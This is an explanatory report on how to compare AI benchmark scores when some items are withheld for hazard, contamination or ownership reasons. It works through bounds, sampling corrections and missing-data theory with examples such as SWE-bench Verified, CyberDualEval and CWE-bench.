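# Comparing AI evaluation scores when some benchmark items are withheld

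## Why items are withheld and what a comparable score means

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks for measuring what AI models can do. Each separately scored question or task is an *item*, and the full set of items that the benchmark's makers intend the score to cover is the *suite*. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and safety researchers and regulators read some of them for signs of dangerous ability. Much of the scores' value comes from comparing them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only kind of evaluation whose results readers can easily compare numerically over time and across laboratories.

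Such a comparison assumes that every model faced the same items, but often they did not, because many benchmark makers withhold part of the suite. *Released items* are those that a given party can see and run. *Withheld items* are those in the suite that are kept from that party. The *withheld share*, w, is the fraction of the suite that is withheld. *Navital Gym* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks built around Indian workflows, has 321 public tasks and 181 private ones, so for the public w is 181/502, or about 36%. A model then has two scores. The *released-set score* covers only the released items, and the *full-suite score* is what the model gets, or would get, on all items.

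Even the size of a suite can be unclear. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, lists three counts for each benchmark: the questions stated in the documentation, those in the public files, and those the auditors scored. The stated and public counts matched for only three benchmarks. Several of the mismatches come from counting conventions, not from withheld questions. For example, SecEval's documentation gives a total of 2,126 questions, but its file holds 2,189. Even so, anyone computing w needs to know which count is the denominator.

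### Reasons for withholding

Some benchmark items are withheld because they are dangerous to publish. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tests how much hazardous biomedical detail deployed models give away, using 480 prompts built from 24 scenarios. It proposes a tiered release. The open tier is to contain descriptions of the scenarios with the dangerous specifics replaced by placeholders, along with the grading rubric, the scoring code and the aggregate results. Researchers who need the unredacted high-risk prompts must apply, stating their purpose, their institution and how they will handle the data, and they may receive only the smallest subset their work requires. Among the models' answers, refusals and general discussion can be shared after routine screening, answers with partial technical detail may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of the open release.

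The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Its makers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, left overtly hazardous material out from the start. Access is still limited. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an update from an industry body that supported the work, describes the dataset as available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers in the field. The hazardous topics that VCT omits are outside the suite rather than withheld from it, so even a perfect estimate of the full-suite score would not measure performance on them.

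A more common reason is *contamination*, a model's exposure to benchmark items or close variants of them before the test. Developers train language models on text collected in bulk, much of it from the web, so a model may see a published question during training, perhaps with its answer, and later get it right without the skill the question was meant to test. People can also look up published questions with a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology questions to novices and found that a few participants had located questions from two public benchmarks, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of the two benchmarks early. VirBench, a benchmark for agents that work with viral sequence data, remains unreleased because it might leak into training corpora. Its paper, *Deterministic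 access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), gives this reason and invites researchers to ask for access.

Withholding items is only one defence against contamination. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) publishes everything, including the reference solutions, and relies on new tasks built from content that was not in training corpora before the release date. This protection presumably weakens as developers train models on newer data. In *Open Security Benchmark*, a framework for testing agents on company security data, Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026) propose periodically regenerating the fictional company behind the questions so that memorised answers become useless. They concede that this does not help against a model overfitted to the fixed questions and table layouts, and say that held-out tasks are the guard against such overfitting.

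The remaining reason is ownership. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a suite of 1,865 software engineering problems, includes 276 drawn from the private code of startups. Its makers cannot legally release these problems, so they publish only the models' results on them. They also withhold another 858 problems to test for overfitting later. For the public, w is therefore about 61%, for two unrelated reasons.

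### Withheld from whom

Whether an item is withheld depends on the party, because the public, the developer of the tested model and an outside evaluator can each have different access to it. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe three SecureBio tests as non-public and also report that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several frontier laboratories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result on all 100 text-only questions in the July 2026 release of one of these tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so the developer evidently had all 100 questions, while the public has none. A developer with this access could train on the items, so readers rely on the licence terms and the developer's discipline to keep them out of the training data.

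Open Security Benchmark builds the question of access into its design. Engelberg and colleagues define three visibility classes for a set of tasks:

- *Open* tasks are there for anyone to run and compare.
- *Gated* tasks come without their reference artifacts, the material against which the scorer grades an answer. The purpose is to protect a leaderboard from the people competing on it.
- *Private* tasks stay, together with their evaluators, inside the organisation whose data they concern, and the results stay out of public comparison.

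When the paper appeared, the open and private classes were in use and the gated leaderboard was still planned. In the gated class, a maker can withhold the answers but show the questions. A maker can also let people run items they cannot see. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on security flaws in code, has 100 public tasks and 150 unreleased ones, and its makers offer to evaluate agents on the unreleased tasks.

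### Secret, unrun and blocked items

The term "withheld items" covers three different situations, and the same reported score means something different in each. Suppose a suite has 20 items, 10 of them public, and a model's reported score is 60%.

| Situation | What the evaluator did | Where the 60% comes from | Full-suite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Ran all 20 items, showed outsiders 10 | 12 of 20 correct | 60%, if the evaluator's account is true |
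| Unrun items | Had and ran only the 10 public items | 6 of 10 correct | Unknown, anywhere from 30% to 80% |
| Blocked items | Submitted all 20, but a safety filter stopped 5 | 9 of 15 correct | 45% if a blocked item counts as a failure; unknown for the model without its filter |

With *secret items*, the score covers every item, but readers have to trust that it is right. For example, *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on production-style work, ran 220 official tasks and released neither the tasks nor the table of which model passed which task. Outsiders can check the published aggregates, but not whether a given answer was graded correctly. The BioDisclose policy allows grades to be released without the text of the answers, so that outsiders can redo the statistics even where they cannot regrade the dangerous responses. Technical remedies include secure enclaves, which are isolated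 computing environments whose hardware can attest which code it ran.

With *unrun items*, the score is incomplete and the missing part has to be estimated. The evaluator's honesty cannot fill the gap, because nobody has the missing results. *Navital Gym* reports no scores at all on its 181 private tasks. Items can also go unrun for mundane reasons. The same paper ran one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on only 50 of the 76 tasks in its customer-support set because the free quota did not cover the rest, and it sensibly kept the result (21 of 50) out of a column for scores out of 76. Human baselines can be incomplete too. SecureBio often assigns experts only a subset of the questions, and in its April 2026 assessment of a pre-release GPT-5.5, the model outperformed every expert on one 96-question biology test except one who had answered only two questions.

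*Blocked items* lower the number of scored items just as unrun items do, but they may be missing for only one model. An evaluator that lacks ten items lacks them for every model it tests, and can still compare the models on the other ten. A safety filter may stop five items for one model and none for its rival. It also stops the items that look most dangerous, so the ones that get through are unlikely to be a fair sample. On BioDisclose, where a low score is the safe one, provider filters stopped 93 of the 480 prompts sent to GPT-5.6-Sol and none of those sent to the other four systems. GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed technical disclosures 103 times, which Zhu and colleagues report as 21.5% of all prompts and 26.6% of the prompts that got through. Both figures are correct, the first for the deployed product and the second for the model's responses to prompts that passed the filter.

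An item's situation can change. For example, the 150 unreleased *CWE-bench* tasks are unrun for anyone who has only downloaded the public set, but they become secret once the makers have run an agent on them.

### What "comparable" can claim

Calling a score comparable can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others. In this section, R is a model's score on the items it took, and F is its score on the full suite.

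The *level claim*, the strongest, is that R approximately equals F, so a reader may take the reported score as the full-suite score. The *scale claim* allows R to differ from F, provided that one conversion rule, the same for every model, leads from R to F or to some other common measure. If the withheld items are easier and every model would score eight points higher on the full suite, each released-set score is wrong as a level, but a five-point gap between two models is still five points. The *order claim*, the weakest, is that the model with the higher R also has the higher F, by whatever margin. The level claim implies the other two, within measurement error, and the scale claim implies the order claim, but the weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones.

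The way the makers chose the released items can support a level claim. If they drew them at random from the suite, standard sampling theory gives the likely error. Otherwise, someone with access to all the items has to run models on both the released and withheld parts and publish the difference. Similar design is weaker evidence. The 858 held-out problems of *SWE-Bench Pro* mirror the public ones but come from different code repositories, and only a test can establish whether they are equally hard. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran such a test with a single agent, Claude Code on the model Opus 4.7. Across subject clusters, the agent's pass rates on the public subset and the full pool correlated at 0.89, and the paper concludes that the public subset is representative. But the pass rate was higher on the full pool, because the private part holds proportionally more of the easier tasks. The correlation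 is good evidence that clusters hard for this agent in the public subset are also hard for it in the full pool. It does not support the level claim, because the public score is lower than the full-pool score.

A scale claim needs less support when both models took the same items under the same conditions, including the same grader. Open Security Benchmark uses AI models as judges, and its makers treat scores as comparable only within a fixed judge configuration. For a similar reason, SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings. When the items differ, the evaluator needs either shared items or models that took both sets to work out how to convert between the scores. This requirement is easy to overlook. For VCT, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found developers reporting different variations of the test. SecureBio's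 52.0% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 is a score on the full set of 322 questions, including those with images, whereas the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the 107 text-only questions of a newer version. The difference between the two scores would mean little until someone has run the same models on both sets.

The conversion must also be the same for every model. Contamination breaks that condition because it raises one model's R without improving its performance on the withheld items, which can reverse the order of two models. In the suite of 20, suppose model A gets 7 of the 10 public items right and model B gets 6. If A saw the public items in training, it might get only 3 of the withheld items right, while B again gets 6. A would then score 50% on the full suite and B would score 60%.

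To show that both parts of a suite rank models in the same order, we need results from several models tested on both parts. The models must rank the same way on each part, with gaps too large to be noise. The 0.89 correlation from *Agents' Last Exam* is high, but it isn't evidence of this because it was calculated across subject clusters for a single agent.

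## What missing items can do to a score

Arithmetic limits how far a released-set score can be from the full-suite score, even when nothing is known about the withheld items. For example, if the makers of a 200-task suite withhold 40 tasks, w is 20%. Model A solves 96 of the 160 released tasks, for a released-set score of 60%, and nobody has run it on the other 40. Its full-suite score would be 48% (96 out of 200) if it failed all 40 and 68% (136 out of 200) if it solved them all.

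To put this generally, let H be the score the model would get on the withheld items, with R and F again standing for the released-set and full-suite scores. Each part of the suite counts in proportion to its size:

F = (1 − w) × R + w × H

For model A, F is 48% plus a fifth of H. Since H can be anything from 0% to 100%, the range of possible full-suite scores is always w wide, however good the model is. Subtracting R from both sides gives an often more useful form, F − R = w × (H − R). The error from using R in place of F is therefore the withheld share times the gap between the scores on the two parts. If model A would score 50% on the withheld tasks, ten points below its released-set score, its full-suite score is 58%, so R is only two points too high.

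The range from 48% to 68% is a *worst-case bound*, a tool most associated with the economist Charles Manski. He first works out the range the data allow with no assumption about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses related bounds for language models that label data, and traces this family of bounds to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995. For model A, assuming that H is within 15 points of R would shrink the range to between 57% and 63%. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the gaps people have measured between released and withheld parts, which the next section covers.

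### When a lead is safe

Model B solves 80 of the 160 released tasks, or 50%, so model A leads by ten points. If we apply the identity to both models and subtract, A's lead on the full suite equals 0.8 times its lead on the released tasks plus 0.2 times its lead on the withheld ones. The released tasks contribute 8 points and the withheld tasks can contribute anywhere from −20 to +20, so A's full-suite lead is between −12 and +28 points.

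In the worst case for A, it fails every withheld task and B solves every one, which reduces A's lead on the full benchmark by w. A's lead on the released set, d, therefore guarantees the order only if (1 − w) × d is greater than w, that is, if d exceeds w/(1 − w). Here that threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 points. Counted in tasks, the leader must be ahead by more than the number withheld. Model A is ahead by 16 tasks and 40 are withheld, so its lead does not guarantee the order.

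The required lead rises quickly with w, the share of items withheld. It is 11 points when w is 10% and 56 points for *Navital Gym*, where 36% of the items are withheld from the public. At 50% it reaches 100 points, so no lead can guarantee the order. *CWE-bench* is past that point because 150 of its 250 tasks (60%) are unreleased.

This is a very demanding standard. Model B solved 16 fewer of the 160 released tasks than model A, so to overtake A it would have to solve at least 17 more of the 40 withheld ones. That seems unlikely for two general-purpose models if the withheld tasks are similar to the released ones, but it is more plausible if A saw the released tasks in training or if a safety filter stops A on the withheld ones. So a lead below the threshold can still be good evidence of which model would score higher on the full benchmark, but this depends on an assumption about the withheld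 tasks.

### What random withholding buys

Suppose the makers chose the 40 tasks by lottery. The 160 released tasks are then a random sample of the suite, and sampling theory gives the likely error of R as an estimate of F. With N tasks in the suite and n released, the standard error is

√(R(1 − R)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The first factor is the usual standard error for a sample from an unlimited supply of tasks, 3.9 points here. The second is the *finite-population correction*, about 0.45, which lowers the error because the sample already contains most of the suite and only the results on the 40 missing tasks are unknown. Their product is about 1.7 points, so a 95% interval for model A's full-suite score runs from roughly 57% to 63%, compared with a range of 48% to 68% if we assume nothing about the missing tasks.

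*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on compressing benchmarks, uses the same correction. It treats the models' scores as fixed, so the only randomness comes from which items are drawn. The 1.7 points likewise account only for chance in which tasks the makers withheld, and not for the additional error that arises when a model's answers vary between runs.

A comparison of two models should use the difference between their results on each task, as *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) does for two test conditions. A lucky draw of easy tasks raises both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the error they share. The standard error of A's ten-point lead is 1.1 points if B solves only tasks that A also solves, and 2.5 points if their successes are unrelated. In both cases the lead is at least four standard errors from zero, though the worst-case rule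 could not guarantee that A is ahead.

Random selection can compensate for a very large missing share. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects for a model to fix. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* describes a random subset of 50 that is cheaper to run. With 90% of the suite missing, the worst-case range is 90 points wide, but random selection keeps the standard error for a model scoring 50% under 7 points.

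These figures assume that the withheld tasks were chosen individually at random. If the makers withhold whole sources, such as every task from certain code repositories, the error can be much larger, because a model's results on tasks from the same source tend to be similar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school mathematics problems generated from templates. As the test problems came from fewer sources, the usual confidence interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread tripled, so the share of intervals that contained the right value fell from 99% to 54%.

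As a remedy, the paper tests multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With ten problems from each of ten sources, this raised the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. In the 200-task example, suppose the tasks come from 20 sources of ten tasks each, the makers withhold four whole sources at random, and ρ is 0.5. The standard error then rises from 1.7 to about 4 points.

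Random selection also makes the released and withheld tasks alike only at the time of selection. The released tasks may be contaminated later, and standard errors don't account for that.

### Why the reason for missing items matters

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. For a benchmark, the missing data are a model's results on the items it did not take. The classification grew out of a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, which defined "missing at random" but, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out, did not mention "missing completely at random".

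- *Missing completely at random*: whether an item is missing has nothing to do with its properties or with how models do on it. A lottery over all 200 tasks achieves this.
- *Missing at random*: whether an item is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. If the makers withheld more hard tasks than easy ones, but drew by lottery within each difficulty level and published the levels, the missing tasks at each level are like the released ones.
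- *Missing not at random*: even among items with the same recorded properties, the missing ones differ in how likely the model is to get them right.

The middle category, "missing at random," has a confusing name because the missing items may look quite different from the rest overall. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's version of it as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore why data are missing and still draw correct conclusions. The paper also notes that the condition is untestable. With a benchmark, however, whoever holds the withheld items can check them by running a model on them, whereas a survey's missing answers may be gone for good.

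Benchmark makers who withhold the most hazardous tasks almost never choose them at random. They choose tasks by what a correct answer would let someone do, which is probably related to how hard the task is. A dangerous laboratory task may demand expertise that is rarely written down, which would make H lower than R. But the withheld tasks can also be easier, as they were in *Agents' Last Exam*. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also fail hazardous tasks that it has the skill to solve. None of these effects appear in the released results, so a small standard error computed from those results would be misleading.

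### Weighting by domain and difficulty

If the makers publish how many tasks of each kind they withheld, an analyst can correct for the mix. Suppose the 200 tasks are 110 easy and 90 hard ones, and the makers withheld mostly hard ones:

| Tasks | In the suite | Withheld | Released | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 110 | 10 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 50 (50%) |
| Hard | 90 | 30 | 60 | 21 (35%) | 30 (50%) |
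| All | 200 | 40 | 160 | 96 (60%) | 80 (50%) |

The analyst estimates each model's results on the withheld tasks from its success rate at the same difficulty level. Model A should solve 7.5 of the ten missing easy tasks and 10.5 of the 30 missing hard ones. That brings its estimated total to 114 out of 200, or 57% instead of 60%. Model B does equally well at both levels, so its estimate stays at 50%, and A's lead shrinks from ten points to seven.

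Weighting works best when the people doing it also controlled the sampling. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) is a reduced test set for spotting money laundering in transaction data. Its designers divided the data into three strata, sampled at random within each and weighted the results. The reduced set matched the full test's precision and recall, two standard measures of detection accuracy, at all 12 sizes they tried, though they caution that this depends on the predictor and the sampling settings.

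Weighting is less useful to an analyst who had no say in what was withheld. It assumes that a model would solve the 30 withheld hard tasks at the same rate as the 60 released ones. If the withheld tasks are the hazardous ones and model A would solve only three of them, its full-suite score is about 53%, and the weighted estimate of 57% is four points too high. Weighting also cannot narrow the worst-case range, because it adds no results. If the makers withhold every task in a domain, the analyst has no success rate to apply to that domain.

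The labels also have to reflect what is hard for models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested 22 language models on three benchmarks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, describes its chemistry questions as particularly hard for the models, so weighting by subject would help there. But the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so weighting by those labels would correct little.

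SWE-bench Verified also has difficulty labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, annotators estimated that 196 problems would take less than 15 minutes to fix and 45 would take more than an hour. Anyone who runs only part of the benchmark can therefore check whether the missing problems have the same mix of difficulty as the rest.

### The 477 of 500 problems OpenAI ran

For some time OpenAI ran only 477 of those 500 problems because, according to its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the other 23 could not run on its infrastructure. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the problems that ran. The same post gives a lower bound of 52.1%, which counts the missing problems as failures. The upper bound, with all 23 solved, is 56.7%. OpenAI listed all 23 by name, so the missing problems are not secret.

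The omission mattered for a close comparison in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, again on 477 problems. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported 74.5% on all 500 and noted that OpenAI's scores used the smaller set. GPT-5's score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the published scores did not show which model was ahead. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about two thirds of the 23 missing problems to stay ahead of Claude Opus 4.1.

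OpenAI's comparisons among its own models are more reliable, because they use the same 477 problems. With 23 problems missing, a lead of more than 23/477, or 4.8 points, guarantees the same order on the full set. GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier model o3 by 5.8 points, so it would stay ahead whatever the results on the other 23. Its 3.9-point lead over GPT-5 mini is too small to guarantee that.

Seven of the 23 missing problems come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from Django, the project with the most problems in the benchmark, so they are not a random sample. Even so, the real effect was probably much smaller than the bounds allow. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, and its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the effect. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but on a public leaderboard that reports results for every problem, it would move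 GPT-5 mini only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

Other differences between the laboratories' tests could easily matter more. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified moved by up to 11 points when only the scaffold changed, according to an Epoch AI finding reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the task. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and reports remaining faults in the tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

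### CyberDualEval's validated subset

In the OpenAI case, w was under 5%. It is far larger in *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models handle security requests that could serve attackers or defenders. The benchmark has 430 tasks, each with three phases: analysing a vulnerability, writing a proof of concept that triggers it, and writing a working exploit. The researchers recorded whether models refused in all 1,290 phases, but could check whether answers were correct in only 401, spread over 257 tasks. The other phases are missing from the success rates, although the models ran them.

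The researchers chose tasks for the validated subset based on whether robust checking was feasible, and they say it is not a random sample. They use the Task Weaponization Score (TWS) to compare its make-up with the full benchmark's. TWS rates, on four levels, how close a correct proof of concept brings someone to a usable attack. A TWS-1 proof of concept only shows that the flaw is reachable, while a TWS-4 one achieves the attack directly or nearly so. The rating measures risk of misuse, not a task's length or how hard the proof of concept is to write.

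| Rating | All 430 tasks | 257 tasks in the subset | 173 tasks outside it | 86 validated exploit phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWS-1 | 23.0% | 34.2% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| TWS-2 | 13.5% | 18.3% | 6.4% | 17.4% |
| TWS-3 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 20.8% | 31.4% |
| TWS-4 | 44.9% | 30.4% | 66.5% | 47.7% |

Saebo and colleagues report the columns for all tasks and for the subset, and the other two columns are calculated from their counts. Counted by task, the subset contains too many low-risk tasks, and two thirds of the tasks left out have the highest rating. The exploit phases are skewed the other way, with hardly any TWS-1 tasks. Using the task-level columns to weight an exploit success rate would therefore shift it in the wrong direction.

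That rate may well overestimate the rate for all 430 exploit phases. In a side experiment, two models produced no working exploits for nine TWS-1 tasks that the researchers had added. The same models succeeded in 15 and 21 of 27 attempts on TWS-4 tasks, even without a proof of concept to start from.

The paper's threat score is the share of risky requests that a model completes successfully. At the paper's main threshold, the benchmark has 703 risky phases, of which 162 are validated. The highest threat score, 63.6%, would be compatible with anything from 15% to 92% on all 703. Every model took the validated phases, so the scores support comparisons between models on those phases, but they are weak estimates of how each model would score on the full benchmark.

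### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the target has been the score on one particular set of tasks, but readers of a benchmark often want to know something broader, such as how well a model fixes software bugs in general. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in it. The full-suite score measures benchmark accuracy.

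The same results can support a firm conclusion about benchmark accuracy and a much weaker one about generalized accuracy. In the NIST tests, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. A common method builds an interval around the average score using the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers these intervals valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy.

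Keller and colleagues also fit *generalized linear mixed models*, which use the language model's ability and each question's difficulty to estimate the chance of a correct answer. These are closely related to the item response models in a later section. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they required more assumptions.

The mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency when an AI model answers the same question repeatedly. A set of the tested AI models averaged about 83% on both of two task types from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their results varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables, but were less consistent on any one question when they judged whether logical arguments were valid. Withholding questions at random would make the score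 on the table problems less reliable than the score on the logic problems, because it depends more on which questions remain. Repeating each question would do more to steady the score on the logic problems.

If items were withheld at random, the remaining ones can be used to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In the 200-task example, the standard error is 1.7 points for benchmark accuracy on the full suite. It is 3.9 points for generalized accuracy, because the finite-population correction no longer applies. Running all 200 tasks would lower that only to 3.5 points, so the 40 missing tasks add little error to the estimate of generalized accuracy.

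If the makers withheld the hazardous tasks, results on the 160 released tasks still show benchmark accuracy on those tasks, and we can use them to estimate generalized accuracy on similar ones. Model A's benchmark accuracy on all 200 tasks is known only to be between 48% and 68% until someone runs the other 40 or justifies an assumption about them. The released results provide no direct evidence about generalized accuracy on hazardous tasks.

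## How closely scores on released and withheld items agree

Papers on five recent benchmarks test models on both released and withheld items and compare the results. Two of the benchmarks, *CWE-bench* and *Agents' Last Exam*, came up earlier. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares results on its public tasks with results on the full pool. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) has 820 reasoning problems that require only widely accessible knowledge. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks that need external tools such as search engines and databases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) draws 1,670 legal questions from Thai court decisions and grades the answers from 0 to 10.

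The last column of the table uses the three claims from the start of the report: the released-set score is close to the full-suite score (level), one conversion rule works for every model (scale), and models keep their order.

| Study | Released and withheld items | Tested on both | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 615 and 205 | 47 configurations of 22 models | Ability estimates correlate at about 0.97 | Order and scale, except between close scores |
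| Bandi and colleagues | 500 and 500, split at random | 20 models | Released score minus withheld score is between −0.8 and +9.6 points | Order, for wide leads |
| *CWE-bench* | 100 and 150 | 11 agents | Rank correlation 0.82, mean gap 2.7 points | Order, for wide leads; level, to within about 5 points |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 498 and 500, plus 672 in reserve | 13 models | Mean difference 0.05 on the 10-point scale, largest 0.16 | Level, for models like those tested |
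| Sun and colleagues | 150 and 1,340 | 1 agent | Correlation of 0.89 across subject clusters | None of the three |

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation near 1 means that models with above-average scores on the released items also have above-average scores on the withheld ones, by a proportionate amount. It does not measure the difference between the two averages. Suppose five models score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40% on the released items and 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20% on the withheld ones. The correlation is 1, but every model scores 20 points higher on the released items. If a quarter of the suite is withheld, each model's released-set score is 5 points above its full-suite score.

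The correlation would also be 1 if every model scored half as much on the withheld items as on the released ones, and a ten-point lead on the released items would then shrink to five points on the withheld ones. So a high correlation can support the order claim, and the scale claim if someone publishes the conversion, but it can't support the level claim by itself.

The correlation in GIM also reveals little about score levels because of how ability was estimated. Patel and colleagues used the results from all configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) to estimate each problem's difficulty. They then held those difficulties fixed and estimated each configuration's ability twice, once from the public problems and once from the private ones. This is a form of item response theory, which a later section explains. If the private problems were harder for every model, their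 estimated difficulties would be higher, and the two ability estimates would still agree. The procedure would also hide contamination that helped every model equally. The spread of estimated difficulties looks the same in the public and private parts, which is better evidence that they are equally hard.

Correlations also depend on how much the tested models differ. Results from *CWE-bench*, which tests agents on finding and repairing security flaws in code, illustrate this. Each score is the average share of attempts that passed.

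| Model behind the agent | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Public rank | Held-out rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% | 63.2% | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Muse Wonder | 64.8% | 67.0% | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8% | 64.5% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.0% | 58.0% | 5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.5% | 54.2% | 6 | 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 52.0% | 44.2% | 7 | 10 |
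| Mistral Large 4 | 46.2% | 45.2% | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.0% | 45.7% | 9 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.0% | 40.7% | 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 47.8% | 11 | 7 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.93. But it is about −0.2 among the top four agents, and also about −0.2 among the bottom five. With so few agents those two figures are mostly noise, but they show where the 0.93 comes from. Both sets of tasks separate the strong agents from the weak ones, and neither is much use for predicting the other's order among agents of similar strength. (The 0.82 that the paper reports is a rank correlation, which uses only the agents' positions.)

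### Which models change places

The top four agents, the next two and the bottom five are the same on the public and held-out *CWE-bench* tasks, so ranks change only within these groups. Gemini 4 Argon falls from first on the public tasks to fourth on the held-out ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro rises from last to seventh.

Eleven agents make 55 pairs. In ten of them, the agent that scores higher on the public tasks scores lower on the held-out ones, and in one more the two agents tie. Some of the reversals are large. For example, Hy4 Preview leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 10.5 points on the public tasks and trails it by 3.6 on the held-out ones.

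Public scores agree much more closely with scores on all 250 tasks. Only three of the 55 pairs change order between the public set and the full suite, and in each of those the public lead is 3 points or less. This is partly because the public tasks make up 40% of the full-suite score. That overlap should be included when estimating the full-suite score, but anyone who wants to know whether the withheld tasks measure the same thing as the public ones should compare the two sets directly.

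The 0.89 that Sun and colleagues report for *Agents' Last Exam* comes from a single agent, so it cannot show whether agents rank in the same order on the released and private tasks. A second agent could find the same subject clusters hard, yet score below the first on the released tasks and above it on the private ones.

Their results on the public tasks suggest how this could happen. The coding agent Cursor passed 20.4% of the public tasks with the model Composer 2.5 and also 20.4% with Opus 4.7. The scores differ by tier, however:

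| Tier | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 34.3% | 29.9% |
| Full-Spectrum | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The private pool has proportionally more Near-Term tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full pool were 70% Near-Term, 20% Full-Spectrum and 10% Last-Exam. If the pass rates in each tier stayed the same, Composer 2.5 would score 27.7% and Opus 4.7 would score 25.2%. The two agents tie on the public tasks, so the difference in tier mix alone would put them 2.5 points apart, without any contamination.

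GIM provides the broadest evidence on ranking, because 47 configurations were tested on both the public and private problems. Patel and colleagues measure ability in logits, and their whole leaderboard spans about 3 logits. The median difference between a configuration's public and private estimates is 0.13 logits, and about one configuration in twenty differs by more than 0.45. For comparison, six models each gained roughly 0.6 to 0.9 logits when their reasoning setting went from low to high. The public problems are therefore enough to distinguish strong configurations from weak ones, but often aren't enough to rank neighbours on the leaderboard.

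### Chance, difficulty, topic and contamination

Nineteen of the 20 models in MCP-Atlas scored higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. Bandi and colleagues report that the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open-source models. They treat gaps this large as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of contamination. That caution seems right, because a gap can have at least four causes.

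*Chance* is the simplest explanation. When 1,000 tasks are split at random into two halves, the gap for a model that passes 65% of them has a standard error of about 3 points. The average gap across the four groups of models is 5.9 points, or about two standard errors. Because the models all took the same tasks, a split that happened to make the public half easier would raise every model's gap at once, so nineteen positive gaps are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the models all solved the same tasks, a shared gap this large would arise in about one random split in twenty, and it would arise less often if their successes overlapped less.

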